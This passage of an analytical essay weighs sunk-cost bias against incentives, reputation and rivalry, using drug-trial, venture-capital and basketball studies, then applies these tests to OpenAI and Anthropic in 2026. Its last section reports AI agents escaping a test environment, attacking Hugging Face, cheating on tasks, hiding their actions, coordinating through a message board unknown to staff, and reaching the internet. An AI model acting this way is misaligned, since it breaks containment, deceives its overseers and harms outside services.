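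Some participants in the third experiment knew that their partner would see their decision about the product, while others knew that it would stay secret. If they were escalating to win trust, they should have done so more often when the partner could see, but the two groups escalated about equally often. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may have absorbed other people's expectations so thoroughly that they follow them without an audience. But sunk-cost bias without any concern for reputation would produce the same result. So the experiments provide good evidence that observers reward escalation, but not that people escalate to get the reward. The sums of money were also small, and 43% of those recruited for the third experiment failed the comprehension checks.

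This finding is compatible with Berg and colleagues' result, because the two concern different kinds of secrecy. In the third experiment, the decision was sometimes secret but the facts about the product never were. In Kanodia's model, everyone sees the decision but only the manager knows the facts behind it. A board that is told every decision but not the evidence for it is in the same position as the employers in that model.

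### A flattering story

Wanting a life story without obvious mistakes could lead people to protect their reputation even when nobody is watching. Doody defends this wish as reasonable. A person suffers what Doody calls "diachronic misfortune" when they make a series of choices that turns out worse, by their own standards, than another series they could have chosen. For example, someone who buys a $100 opera ticket and then stays at home could have kept the $100 by not buying the ticket. Going to the opera hides the mistake, because the person can then say that the evening went as planned.

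This explains why people feel pressure to honour some sunk costs but not others. People don't burn down their houses to get some use out of their fire insurance, because doing so wouldn't make their story more flattering. Doody also imagines a customer who asks an opera house to change a $1,000 bill and accidentally gets a ticket in place of one of the $100 notes. The customer has lost $100 but feels little pressure to use the ticket, because they never chose to buy it.

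Doody traces the wish for a flattering story to people's dependence on one another. People look for teammates whose behaviour they can understand and whose judgement they can trust, so it helps to appear consistent and hide one's mistakes. Over time, people have come to want to appear this way for its own sake. Honouring a sunk cost can satisfy that desire, and Doody concludes that doing so need not be irrational as long as nothing outweighs the desire.

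Doody anticipates the objection that this defends something other than honouring sunk costs. A large enough payment can make it rational to poke yourself in the eye, but the reason to do it is the payment. Similarly, a manager who finishes a project to impress a future employer has a forward-looking reason, and past spending matters only because the employer will judge the manager by it. The objection is weaker against someone who wants to redeem an old decision even if nobody will ever know about it. That person does give weight to the past, and Doody argues that people can reasonably care about redeeming their past decisions.

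In either case the shareholders pay for the manager's flattering story, so Doody's argument doesn't show that the company should let the manager decide.

### Companies with only one drug

Drug development is a good place to study these incentives because companies must test each drug in stages and decide after each stage whether to continue. Phase I trials mainly test safety, Phase II trials test whether the drug works, and Phase III trials repeat the test on many more patients. In *Organizational Scope and Investment*, Guedj and Scharfstein (2004) followed 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared mature companies with early-stage ones, which had no drug on the market and often only one in trials.

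| | Moved to Phase II within two years | Patients whose tumours shrank in Phase II | Moved on to Phase III within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature companies | 45% | 12% | 35% |
| All early-stage companies | 61% | 6% | 14% |
| Early-stage companies with ample cash | 76% | 4% | 3% |

Early-stage companies were more willing to start Phase II, but their drugs then did worse. The difference was largest for those with at least $30 million in cash, which took only one of 31 drugs on to Phase III. Early-stage companies with less money behaved more like mature ones, presumably because they had to persuade outside investors to pay for the next trial.

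Guedj and Scharfstein explain this with a simple rule. Let p be the chance that a Phase II trial succeeds, X the value of the drug if it does, I the cost of the trial and A what the company could get for the drug if it stopped now. The company should go ahead if

pX − I ≥ A.

If managers also get a private benefit b from keeping the project going, they go ahead if

pX − I + b ≥ A.

Suppose a trial costs $24 million, success is worth $400 million, and the drug is worth nothing if abandoned. The company should go ahead if the chance of success is at least 6%. A manager who values continuing at an extra $8 million, whatever the result, will go ahead at 4%. This extra value may be large in an early-stage company, because cancelling the only drug could close the company or make the managers' expertise useless, whereas managers in a mature company can move to another drug.

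The private benefit b takes the same place as λS in the rule for a biased decision-maker, so incentives and sunk-cost bias look alike from outside. Incentives better explain the difference between early-stage and mature companies. Both had already paid for a Phase I trial, so sunk-cost bias would explain the difference only if the bias were stronger in early-stage companies. Larger potential payoffs do not seem to explain it, because the early-stage companies' drugs were not noticeably more novel, and the few that reached the market sold less, with average third-year sales of $108 million against $204 million for mature companies.

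Guedj and Scharfstein acknowledge that b could also represent excessive optimism. People who start a company around a single drug probably believe in it more than a manager choosing among many drugs does, and ample cash lets them act on that belief. The study therefore supports an explanation based on incentives but doesn't rule out honest overconfidence.

Managers at a developer whose whole business is advanced AI have fewer other projects to move to than managers at Google, which could stop training a model and still have a large business to run. In this respect, the developer resembles the early-stage drug companies. The comparison is weaker for a pause than for a permanent halt, since a pause need not close the company or make anyone's expertise useless.

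### Paid to keep projects moving

Large companies can create a similar incentive through pay. Da Rin, Larson and Testoni (2025), in *Firm Boundaries and Incentives*, studied drug companies that reward managers for moving projects to the next stage of trials. The share of companies in their sample that tied pay to research goals rose from 14% in 2000 to 69% in 2020. When companies introduced such goals, managers advanced more drugs developed in-house, and those drugs were less promising.

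The effect appeared in Phase II, where the research team knows much more about a drug than its superiors. In that phase, companies with these pay schemes had a lower success rate for their own drugs, relative to drugs they had licensed from other firms. In Phases I and III, where less information is private, the schemes either made no difference or helped. Phase II is also where most drugs fail, so a team is unlikely to be blamed for advancing a weak one. Da Rin and colleagues quote an industry analysis, according to which team members "may be praised for their perseverance" even when a weak project eventually ends.

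This is the clearest evidence from the field studies that incentives matter, because sunk-cost bias should affect managers whatever formula sets their bonuses. But the companies chose when to change how they paid managers, so those that made the change may have differed from the rest in other ways. The result also fits Kanodia's view that managers can continue when the company should stop because they have private information.

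### Delays that should not matter

Guenzel and Liu (2024), in *Excess Commitment in R&D*, looked for persistence with drug projects at companies that had plenty of other drugs to develop. Their sample contains 11,228 projects that had each completed a Phase I or Phase II trial and met its goals. On average, trials finished almost a year later than planned. An unexpected delay uses up time and money but doesn't by itself make a drug more promising. Yet companies were less likely to drop drugs whose trials had run late. They dropped about 31% of projects overall, and a typical increase in delay (one standard deviation) lowered that figure by about 4 percentage points.

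A company might take longer over a trial because it was learning something useful. Guenzel and Liu therefore isolated delays caused when the hospitals and clinics running the trial became busier with other trials. These delays had a similar effect and were unrelated to independent estimates of the drugs' chances of approval, which makes it unlikely that the delayed drugs were better.

The causes of this persistence are harder to identify. The effect of delay was about twice as strong when the same chief executive was in charge at the beginning and end of the trial. Guenzel similarly found that chief executives held on to their own expensive acquisitions. The effect was also stronger among chief executives whose wealth depended more on the share price. This suggests an incentive to continue, because investors might see the cancellation of a delayed drug as a sign of a bad company or manager.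 But, as in Guenzel's study of mergers, the effect was no stronger among younger chief executives, which is evidence against career concerns as an explanation. Guenzel and Liu think concern for reputation and psychological motives both play a part, but their data cannot separate the two.

Continuing with delayed drugs was bad for companies but not always for patients. Companies that did so started fewer new projects, especially for other diseases, but delay also made them more likely to bring drugs to market for diseases that lacked treatments. Guenzel and Liu found no statistically significant increase in harmful side effects among the additional drugs that reached the market because of delay. The balance might be very different for an AI model that could injure people who never agreed to use it.

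### Investors who keep paying

Venture capital funds are in a good position to stop failing projects that managers want to continue, because they usually pay for a young company in several rounds and can refuse at each one. Guler (2007), in *Throwing good money after bad?*, combined interviews with records of American venture capital investments from 1989 to 2004. The funds became less likely to end an investment as they took part in more rounds, although their expected returns fell from one round to the next.

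This pattern alone can't distinguish incentives from bias, because past spending and the number of people with a stake in continuing both grow with each round. Falling returns don't prove that another round was a mistake either. If a fund's expected profit on each new dollar falls from 50 cents to 10 cents, it should still invest unless it has a better use for the money. *A study of decision making, capabilities and performance* uses a more demanding test. If funds stop at the right times, the pattern of their decisions over successive rounds should match the pattern of companies' success, but the study found that the two differed systematically.

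Guler attributes the reluctance to stop partly to politics within the funds and partly to pressure from co-investors and the institutions that finance them. A partner who has championed a company may need colleagues' support for the next deal, and a fund that withdraws may upset co-investors it hopes to work with again. These incentives could influence people who have no attachment to past spending. Guler adds that safeguards against individual bias can create such pressures. Asking a committee to approve each round may stop one partner from clinging to a favourite, but it also lets members trade favours.

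Funds may also find failure hard to recognise. A companion study, *An Empirical Examination of Management of Real Options* (Guler, 2007), found that a fund's experience and its distance from a company helped explain how it treated unsuccessful companies but not successful ones. Guler suggests that signs of progress are easier to interpret than signs of failure. Some funds may therefore keep investing because they have misread the evidence, which is neither sunk-cost bias nor a response to incentives.

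### When the chief executive leaves

A change of chief executive removes the person with most to lose by admitting an old mistake, but doesn't change how much money has already been spent. Weisbach (1995), in *CEO Turnover and the Firms Investment Decisions*, found that companies became more likely to sell recent acquisitions at a loss, or ones the press considered unprofitable, when their management changed. The increase was about the same whether the chief executive had resigned or apparently retired at 65. Retirement at 65 depends on age, so a bad acquisition is unlikely to have caused both the departure and the sale in those cases. However, only ten of the sales in the study followed a change of chief executive.

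In *CEO Investment Cycles*, Pan, Wang and Weisbach (2013) found the same pattern among 5,420 chief executives who took office between 1980 and 2009. New chief executives disposed of unusually many business units in their first three years. The additional disposals were of units that a predecessor had established and that ranked in the bottom tenth for operating performance. Disposals also rose when the previous chief executive had left because of death, illness or retirement. The increase was smaller when the new chief executive came from the old management team, or when the old managers kept many board seats.

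Pan and colleagues interpret this as evidence that chief executives are unwilling to give up on their own bad investments. It does suggest that the obstacle is mainly the person, not the company's past spending. But the person could be protecting a reputation or avoiding an uncomfortable admission, and a successor would have neither motive. Members of the old team might also hesitate for either reason. These studies therefore can't separate the effects of incentives from those of bias.

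A new chief executive also has an incentive to sell a struggling business, because they can blame the loss on a predecessor and may then find it easier to show an improvement. The units sold had performed poorly, so many probably should have been sold, but some successors may have sold too soon.

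## Tests that separate bias from forward-looking reasons

A new chief executive's decision to sell a business doesn't show why the previous one kept it. The fact that companies seldom abandon projects they have spent a great deal on doesn't prove bias either. The remaining cost falls as a project nears completion, so an unbiased company would also become more likely to continue. Even among projects with the same remaining cost, those with the most money already spent on them tend to be the ones somebody had good reason to keep.

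### Why survivors look stubborn

Ott, Masset and colleagues (2021), in *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents*, imagine an economist who stops for coffee on her way to work. The queue is equally long on Monday and Tuesday. On Monday she loses interest while waiting and leaves. On Tuesday she has slept badly and wants coffee more to begin with, so she stays despite the same loss of interest. Anyone who studied only her long waits would mostly see days like Tuesday. They would find that the longer she had waited, the more likely she was to stay, even with the same time left to wait. Yet she gives no weight to the time she has spent. Statisticians call this attrition bias, an error that arises because the cases that drop out differ from those that remain.

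The same thing can happen with projects. Suppose a company starts 100 of them, half strong and half weak, and each year drops 10% of the strong ones and 50% of the weak ones.

| Year | Strong projects at the start | Weak projects at the start | Dropped during the year | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 30 | 30% |
| 2 | 45 | 25 | 17 | 24% |
| 3 | 40.5 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 19% |

Each project's chance of being dropped stays the same, and nobody weighs past spending. The company still seems to grow more attached to its projects as it spends more on them, because more of the weak ones have been dropped. By the start of the third year, strong projects make up 76% of those left. An outsider who could tell strong projects from weak ones would see that each group is dropped at a constant rate, but outsiders usually can't see how confident a company is in its own projects. Attrition may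 explain part of Guler's finding that venture capital funds became less likely to end an investment in later rounds. It can't easily explain all of it, because attrition should have left the funds with better investments, but the investments' expected returns fell.

Ott and colleagues were responding to an experiment in which mice, rats and people could wait for a reward, such as a food pellet or a short video, or give up at any moment. With the same time left, those who had already waited longer were less likely to quit, and the experimenters took this as evidence of sunk-cost bias.

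To test that reading, Ott and colleagues simulated an agent with no memory of what it had spent. Its willingness to wait varied between trials, with a mean of 18 seconds and a standard deviation of 5. It accepted any offer shorter than its current willingness, which then changed randomly during the wait, and it quit if its willingness fell below the time remaining. Over a million trials, the agent behaved much as the animals had. For example, it could have 10 seconds left after waiting 5 seconds of a 15-second offer or 15 seconds of a 25-second offer. With these settings, it accepts about 73% of 15-second offers but only 8% of 25-second ones, so it reaches the second point only when it started out unusually willing to wait.

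Redish, Abram and colleagues (2022), several of whom had worked on the original experiment, reject this explanation in *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions*. They reran the simulation with an agent that accepted every offer, which weakened the attrition bias, and the apparent sunk-cost effect was as strong as before. They conclude that the model is sensitive to sunk costs, since its agent becomes less likely to quit as time passes. But they measured attrition only by the agent's willingness at the start. Willingness also drifts during the wait, and the trials in which it falls end early, so the trials that remain are again those with higher willingness. The agent still decides by comparing its present willingness with the time remaining, which is a forward-looking rule whatever pattern it produces.

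Their better criticism is that the simulation could match the size of the effect in rodents only by misrepresenting other features of how the animals quit. The animals may well have a real bias, but the original pattern can't establish it.

A better experiment would change the remaining time at random while the subject is waiting. Two people might both learn that they have 10 seconds to go, one after waiting 5 seconds and the other after 15. When Ott and colleagues simulated this, the false effect disappeared. A sunk-cost effect did appear when they gave the agent a real bias, by increasing the time it was willing to wait by one second for every second it had already waited. The method assumes that the old offer stops influencing the subject once the new one arrives, which may not be true of someone who began unusually keen.

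### Basketball's early draft picks

Professional basketball is a good place to look for the bias outside the laboratory because players' performance and playing time are public. Teams in the National Basketball Association (NBA) choose new players in turn at an annual draft, and a team that uses an early turn on one player gives up the others it could have had. Staw and Hoang (1995), in *Sunk Costs in the NBA*, found that players chosen earlier got more time on court and stayed with their teams longer, after allowing for performance, injuries and position. In a player's second season, each place earlier in the draft meant about 23 more minutes on court. The first player chosen would play about 640 minutes more than a comparable player chosen 29th, in a league where few players exceed 3,000 minutes a season.

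The effect could have causes other than sunk-cost bias. The weakest teams usually choose first, so their new players may get more time because the substitutes are poor. Draft order may also contain information about ability that the performance statistics miss. Camerer and Weber (1998), in *The Econometrics and Behavioral Economics of Escalation of Commitment*, expected the effect to vanish once they accounted for these explanations. They first reproduced the original result with data on 229 players from later drafts. They then predicted each player's performance from earlier results and draft position, so that the prediction included any useful information in draft position. Finally, they checked whether draft position still predicted playing time among players with the same predicted performance.

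It did, but the effect was about half as large. Each place was worth 14 minutes in the second season and 2 minutes by the fifth, and the effect was statistically significant only in the second and third seasons.

Eyster (2002), in *Rationalizing the Past*, objects that a team may start with too high an opinion of a player it drafts early and then learn very slowly. Suppose a team expects an early pick to score 20 points a game and a late pick to score 10, and gives these expectations as much weight as two seasons of evidence. Both players in fact score 12. The team's estimates are 17.3 and 10.7 after one season, and 14.7 and 11.3 after four. The early pick gets more playing time throughout, and the gap halves, much as it does in the data, even though nobody in the example cares about the wasted pick. Camerer and Weber acknowledge that optimistic beliefs or slow learning fit their results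 as well as sunk-cost bias does. They add that the team most likely to draft a player is the one that overrates him most.

Trades could help separate bias from forward-looking reasons, because a player's new team didn't use the draft pick on him. Eyster writes that in the version Camerer and Weber published in 1999, the effect was much smaller for traded players. But in their 1998 working paper, Camerer and Weber dropped this comparison and two other controls from the final analysis because these were generally insignificant or didn't help explain the effect.

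*Are Sunk Costs Irrelevant?* (Leeds, Leeds and Motomura, 2013) compares players on either side of the boundary between the draft's two rounds. Under rules introduced in 1995, first-round players get guaranteed three-year contracts, while second-round players often have no guarantee. The last player chosen in the first round and the first chosen in the second should be about equally good, but the team owes the first-round player much more whether or not he plays. Among 409 players drafted between 1995 and 2005, being just inside the first round brought no extra playing time, and the few significant differences favoured second-round players. This is good evidence against a large effect of guaranteed pay, but weaker evidence against a bias that grows a little with each place in the draft, which would cause no jump at the boundary. An effect could also be hidden because only the better second-round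 players get onto a team.

The University of Guelph's *Highly Paid NBA Players Often Get More Court Time Than Deserved* (2019) describes research that used salaries instead of draft order. When two players performed equally well, the better-paid one played slightly more. But teams pay most for the players they rate most highly, so Eyster's objection applies too. If economists can't separate bias from forward-looking reasons with decades of game statistics, they have little hope of doing so from the outward behaviour of one AI developer.

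### What each cause predicts

A change that affects only one of the causes can distinguish it from the others. For a project that would stop without one particular cause, the table gives the likely result of six changes under each possible cause.

| Change | Sunk-cost bias | Reputation | Rivalry | Exit cost | Option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less past spending, same future | Stops | May stop | Continues | Continues | Continues |
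| New decision-maker | May stop | Stops | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Private information made public | Continues | Stops | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Rival removed by a binding joint pause | Continues | May stop | Stops | Continues | May stop |
| Exit cost removed | Continues | Continues | Continues | Stops | Continues |
| Newcomer gets the project free | Stops | Stops | Continues | Continues | Continues |

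No single test identifies sunk-cost bias with certainty. For example, if a project stops when a new manager takes over, the previous manager could have continued it because of either bias or concern for reputation. Bias is the more likely of the two if the project had continued even after the previous manager's information became public.

### Changing the past

The most direct test of bias compares projects that have the same future but, by chance, different past costs. Guenzel's study of mergers is the clearest example from real companies. Few AI developers will provide such a comparison. When a training run costs more than planned, the overrun is usually evidence about the remaining cost, or leaves less money for alternatives, so the projects being compared no longer have the same future. A larger loss may also embarrass a manager more, in which case concern for reputation would produce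 the same result as bias.

An experiment by Dick and Lord, which Eyster describes, comes close to the ideal test. Eighty business students chose repeatedly among three shops that paid them points, and half had to pay a 100-point membership fee to use the best one. When that shop became no better than the second-best early in the game, those who had paid the fee used it in an average of 6.25 of the last eight rounds, compared with 4.65 for those who hadn't. When the change came later, after members had earned back the fee, there was no such difference. This suggests that people who hadn't yet earned back the fee kept using the shop to justify it. But the highest scorers won a cash prize, and the fee left those who paid it 100 points behind, so the two groups' future prospects weren't quite identical.

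Tests for sunk-cost bias should also look for too little persistence. In an experiment by Heath, also in Eyster's review, people who had invested $6.58 learned that they needed to put in another $1.55 to get back $6.66. Of these, 58% refused, while nobody refused in a group that faced the same choice without having invested before. Past spending made people stop when they should have gone on, apparently because their total spending would exceed the return.

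The newcomer test is to consider whether somebody who received the half-finished project free would complete it. This test can also mislead, because a real newcomer may lack the company's forward-looking reasons as well as its past. Camerer and Weber give the example of a restaurant chain whose renovation of one dining room has gone over budget. Suppose that finishing will cost $1 million and bring in $0.8 million, with a one-in-four chance that the result is good enough to repeat at other branches for a further $2 million gain. Finishing is then worth $0.3 million to the chain, but a newcomer with only one restaurant would lose $0.2 million and should stop. An AI developer may similarly learn from a model that loses money how to build the next one, so the imagined newcomer must have the same other projects, rivals and contracts as the developer.

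In practice the newcomer is nearly always imaginary, so the company answers for it. Its directors can easily say they would take the project for free. An actual offer or refusal from an outside firm that could use the project is stronger evidence.

### Changing the person or the audience

A change of manager provides another test. Guenzel mentions research by Jin and Scherbina, who found that mutual fund managers were less reluctant to close losing positions when they had inherited them. But a new manager also brings new beliefs, besides not having made the original investment. The old manager may have bought the shares out of a sincere high opinion that the new one never shared. A board may also have appointed the new manager specifically to change direction.

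Eyster cites a study of 2,226 American companies by Barron, Chulkov and Waddell, in which companies were more likely to end an operation after a top executive left, and the increase was larger after two years than after one. This timing can rule out the possibility that companies had already decided to end the operations and then dismissed those responsible, since the closures should then have come sooner. Successors who disagreed with their predecessors could still produce this pattern.

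The experiment by Berg and colleagues suggests that making private information public should affect managers who continue a project in order to hide a mistake. This tests for that motive only if the people in charge already knew the information. If they didn't, a board that halts a project after seeing an alarming safety report may have done so because it believed the report.

Where publicity isn't possible, it may help to compare people who have more to lose with people who have less. Camerer and Weber suggest that if reputation is the cause, partners in law firms should settle cases sooner than associates who still hope for promotion.

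Asking people for their reasons can't replace these comparisons, because managers who are protecting their careers won't say so, and those with sunk-cost bias may sincerely believe they are worried about a rival. A stated reason is more credible when it commits the speaker to something. For instance, a company that says it is carrying on because of its rivals can specify in advance what evidence of a rival's pause would lead it to pause as well.

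### Changing what lies ahead

If a rival disappears, the result is hard to interpret, because a company in the prisoner's dilemma does better by continuing even when its rival pauses, and the finished model may be worth more with less competition. Offering a binding joint pause is a better test, since a company that continues only because of its rivals should accept. But acceptance doesn't prove that rivalry was the cause, because a joint pause also lets managers stop without admitting a mistake and reduces what the company loses by waiting for more information. Refusal is more informative, provided the company believes the pause will bind the others.

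Rivalry can also provoke emotions that keep people going. In a dollar auction, players bid for a dollar and everyone, including the losers, pays their last bid. Bids often rise well above a dollar. Camerer and Weber suspect this is partly because each new bid hurts the other players and makes them want to retaliate. They propose having people bid against a computer program that stops at an unknown point. If anger at other people drives the bidding, bids should rise much less against the program. If people keep bidding because they can't bear to lose what they have already bid, replacing the opponent should make little difference.

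Reducing the exit cost is easier to arrange, for example if a supplier agrees to waive a cancellation fee. A company that continues only because of the fee will then stop. A slightly biased company may stop too, since a lower exit cost makes stopping more attractive to any company.

None of these changes isolates option value, but giving the developer the missing knowledge from another source does. If another laboratory has run the same trial and shares a conclusive result, a developer that was continuing only to learn the answer has no reason to fund its own trial.

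### Two causes at once

More than one cause may keep a real project going. In case B, the remaining cost is $2 billion, the finished model is worth $0.5 billion and the exit cost is $1 billion. Suppose the developer also gives a weight of λ = 0.1 to the $6 billion it has spent. Continuing then feels like a loss of $0.9 billion and stopping like a loss of $1 billion, so the developer continues. Without the bias, it would compare losses of $1.5 billion and $1 billion, and stop. Without the exit cost, it would compare a loss of $0.9 billion with no loss, and also stop. An investigator who tested only for bias could conclude that bias was the cause, and one who tested only for the exit cost could conclude that the exit cost was, but the developer continues only because both are present.

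Stronger causes can mask each other's effects. If λ rises to 0.5 and the exit cost to $2 billion, removing only the bias gives continuing a score of −1.5 and stopping a score of −2, so the developer continues. Removing only the exit cost gives continuing +1.5 and stopping 0, so the developer still continues. Someone who tested each change separately would wrongly conclude that neither cause mattered, when removing both would stop the project. With five possible causes, there are soon more combinations to test than decisions that any developer makes.

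### Bias hidden in a forecast

The hardest bias to detect never appears as an appeal to past spending. Suppose a developer ignores sunk costs when it decides, but past spending has raised its estimate of the finished model's value from V to V + λS. It continues if

(V + λS) − R > −E,

which is exactly the condition for the openly biased developer. In case B with λ = 0.1, the forecast rises from 0.5 to 1.1 billion dollars, just enough to justify finishing. An auditor who searched the calculation for sunk costs would find none. Replacing the managers wouldn't help if their successors kept the forecast, and the newcomer test would fail if the imaginary newcomer used it.

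Some evidence suggests that decisions can shape forecasts in this way. Arkes and Hutzel gave people a version of the radar-blank plane problem and varied the order of the questions. Those who first said whether they would invest put the plane's chance of success at 0.57 on average, while those who estimated the chance first put it at 0.50. Eyster infers that beliefs follow actions, not the other way round. The experiment suggests that choosing raises the estimate, but people might defend any choice they had just made, whether or not they had already spent money.

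Estimates of danger may also be biased. Eyster describes a model by Akerlof and Dickens in which workers in a dangerous industry refuse safety equipment because wearing it would conflict with their belief that the job is safe. A developer might similarly play down a warning because taking it seriously would make its earlier spending look reckless.

An independent forecast can reveal inflated expectations. Camerer and Weber suggest studying racehorses, because betting odds give a public estimate of each horse's chances. An owner who paid a lot for a young horse may keep entering it in good races after it has run badly, since in a lower class of race anyone may buy it at a set price. If expensive horses in the good races have longer odds than cheap ones, their owners are persisting too long. But they could be persisting because they overrated the horses when they bought them.

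Distinguishing estimates inflated by past spending from honest optimism requires forecasts from several dates. An optimist's estimate is high before the money is spent, and a slow learner's falls gradually as bad news arrives. Neither has any reason to raise the estimate after an accidental cost that reveals nothing about the project. If a developer's forecast rises whenever such costs rise, past spending is probably influencing it. The test needs dated forecasts that the company made before it knew anyone would check them, and few companies let outsiders see those.

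## What AI developers did after the warnings of 2026

Outsiders rarely see a developer's private forecasts, but they can compare what a company says after a warning with what it does. They have more evidence than usual from 2026, because OpenAI stopped part of its work twice within three months.

### From the Hugging Face attack to the November models

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and attacked Hugging Face, which runs a popular platform for sharing AI models. They also hacked four other services, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Martin says the agents were trying to cheat on their assigned tasks and hid what they were doing. They had worked together for months beforehand, leaving one another notes on a message board. OpenAI's staff didn't know about the board, so neither sunk costs nor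 competition with rivals is needed to explain why the company didn't stop the agents sooner.

The next warning came from OpenAI's own tests. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Four days earlier, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

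By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra reached the critical level. It wrote in *Path to Astra* that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra in early September, with stronger safeguards.

Some of the most prominent warnings then came from the companies' own researchers. On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Two days later Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic. Axios reports that Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

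On Saturday 12 September the heads of the companies joined in. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at 10 a.m., and an hour later Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. and Hassabis at 7 p.m.

Eight days later an OpenAI agent got onto the public internet during training, which led OpenAI to pause training for a second time. It resumed on 1 October. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. Amodei published his second essay on 30 November.

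### Money still to come

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The company still made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit the quarter before. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had been preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of more than a trillion dollars.

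None of this is a sunk cost. Future sales and share prices belong in V, the value of carrying on, or in E if stopping would destroy them. Berkowitz writes that most people realise there is too much money at stake to just stop. This refers to money the companies still hope to earn, though a reader could easily take it to mean money already spent.

Revenue of $17 billion a quarter is about $185 million a day. A short pause in training would not interrupt it, because customers pay for finished models. But share prices can react immediately. Martin notes that AI shares fell in the week after the leaders called for a slowdown, before anyone could see whether the companies would slow down. If a promise to slow down took 5% off a trillion-dollar valuation, shareholders would lose $50 billion, and an executive who owned a thousandth of the company would lose $50 million. An executive who hopes to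 sell shares soon has more reason to fear that loss than an owner who plans to wait ten years.

Altman seemed to accept a loss of this kind. In an interview that Fortune released on 12 September, he said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. The delay may have cost OpenAI less than it seemed to, since the company may have expected a poor price for its shares. Marcus (2026), in *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?*, suggests that price wars with Chinese models, doubts about OpenAI's revenue projections and growing legal liability were perhaps part of the reason for the delay.

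### The reasons they gave

The leaders' stated reasons were almost entirely about the future. In the September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The reasons for not stopping altogether were the future benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first.

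Amodei also said a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out attacks and researchers would have learned little by studying them. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This is the argument for waiting in order to learn. It gives a company a coherent reason to favour delay now after opposing it three years earlier, and that reason does not depend on how much the company spent in between.

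Such statements are weak evidence about motives, especially from a chief executive who is preparing to sell shares. The public record is evidence against a crude version of the sunk-cost charge, in which leaders openly cite past spending as a reason to continue, as the senator did with the half-built waterway. But it doesn't show whether past spending has raised their estimate of what a model will be worth.

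### What stopped OpenAI, and what let it start again

OpenAI's two pauses are better evidence, because stopping cost it something.

| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | An agent reached the public internet during training |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models |
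| Length | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run | 11 days, counted from the incident |
| What changed before work resumed | More isolation and monitoring | Tighter security and no internet access in training |

During the first pause, OpenAI continued its other research and its product work. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said the new monitoring required computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used. It also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

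The length of the second pause is less certain. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) counts 11 days from 20 September. But according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI at first stopped only the affected training run and decided on the wider pause later. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) dates that decision to 25 September or soon after. If so, most of the work stopped for only about six days.

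In each case OpenAI was reacting to a specific failure or test result of its own. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, and Pachocki's and Coxon's warnings appeared in early September, but OpenAI gave none of these as a reason for stopping. This fits the laboratory finding that people escalate when feedback is ambiguous. An estimate that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone is much easier to dispute than the fact that an agent has got past a company's internet restrictions.

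OpenAI had also committed in advance to part of its response. Its Preparedness Framework, a written policy on dangerous capabilities, required it to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). That makes it easier to believe that OpenAI was learning from its tests. But the policy required only safeguards, and OpenAI itself judged whether it had them. It released the model about a month later. It was also rewriting the policy, most of which dated from 2023. Because OpenAI could change the policy after seeing a test result, the commitment was not very binding.

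The pauses are only slight evidence that OpenAI is free of sunk-cost bias. The work it held back longest was its largest planned run, which had not begun. Almost all the cost of such a run is still to come, so both a biased and an unbiased developer should find it the easiest to postpone. Pausing a run already under way doesn't test the bias well either, because the company keeps the half-trained model and can return to it. The bias should matter most when a company has to abandon something, and neither pause required OpenAI to write off a model.

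OpenAI's conditions for resuming covered less than the warnings did. During the second pause, it promised to resume only when it was "confident" of additional safeguards, which outsiders had no way to check. Its more concrete promises were to verify that it had closed the gap in its network restrictions and to do more red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* describes similar changes. Such changes make it harder for an agent to escape, but they don't show that it has stopped trying to. Pachocki's warning covered alignment as well as monitoring, and in August Altman had said that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

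On 28 September, with the second pause still in force, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that aviation and nuclear power use, but OpenAI said it was still working towards that standard. OpenAI resumed training three days later. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced safety cases.

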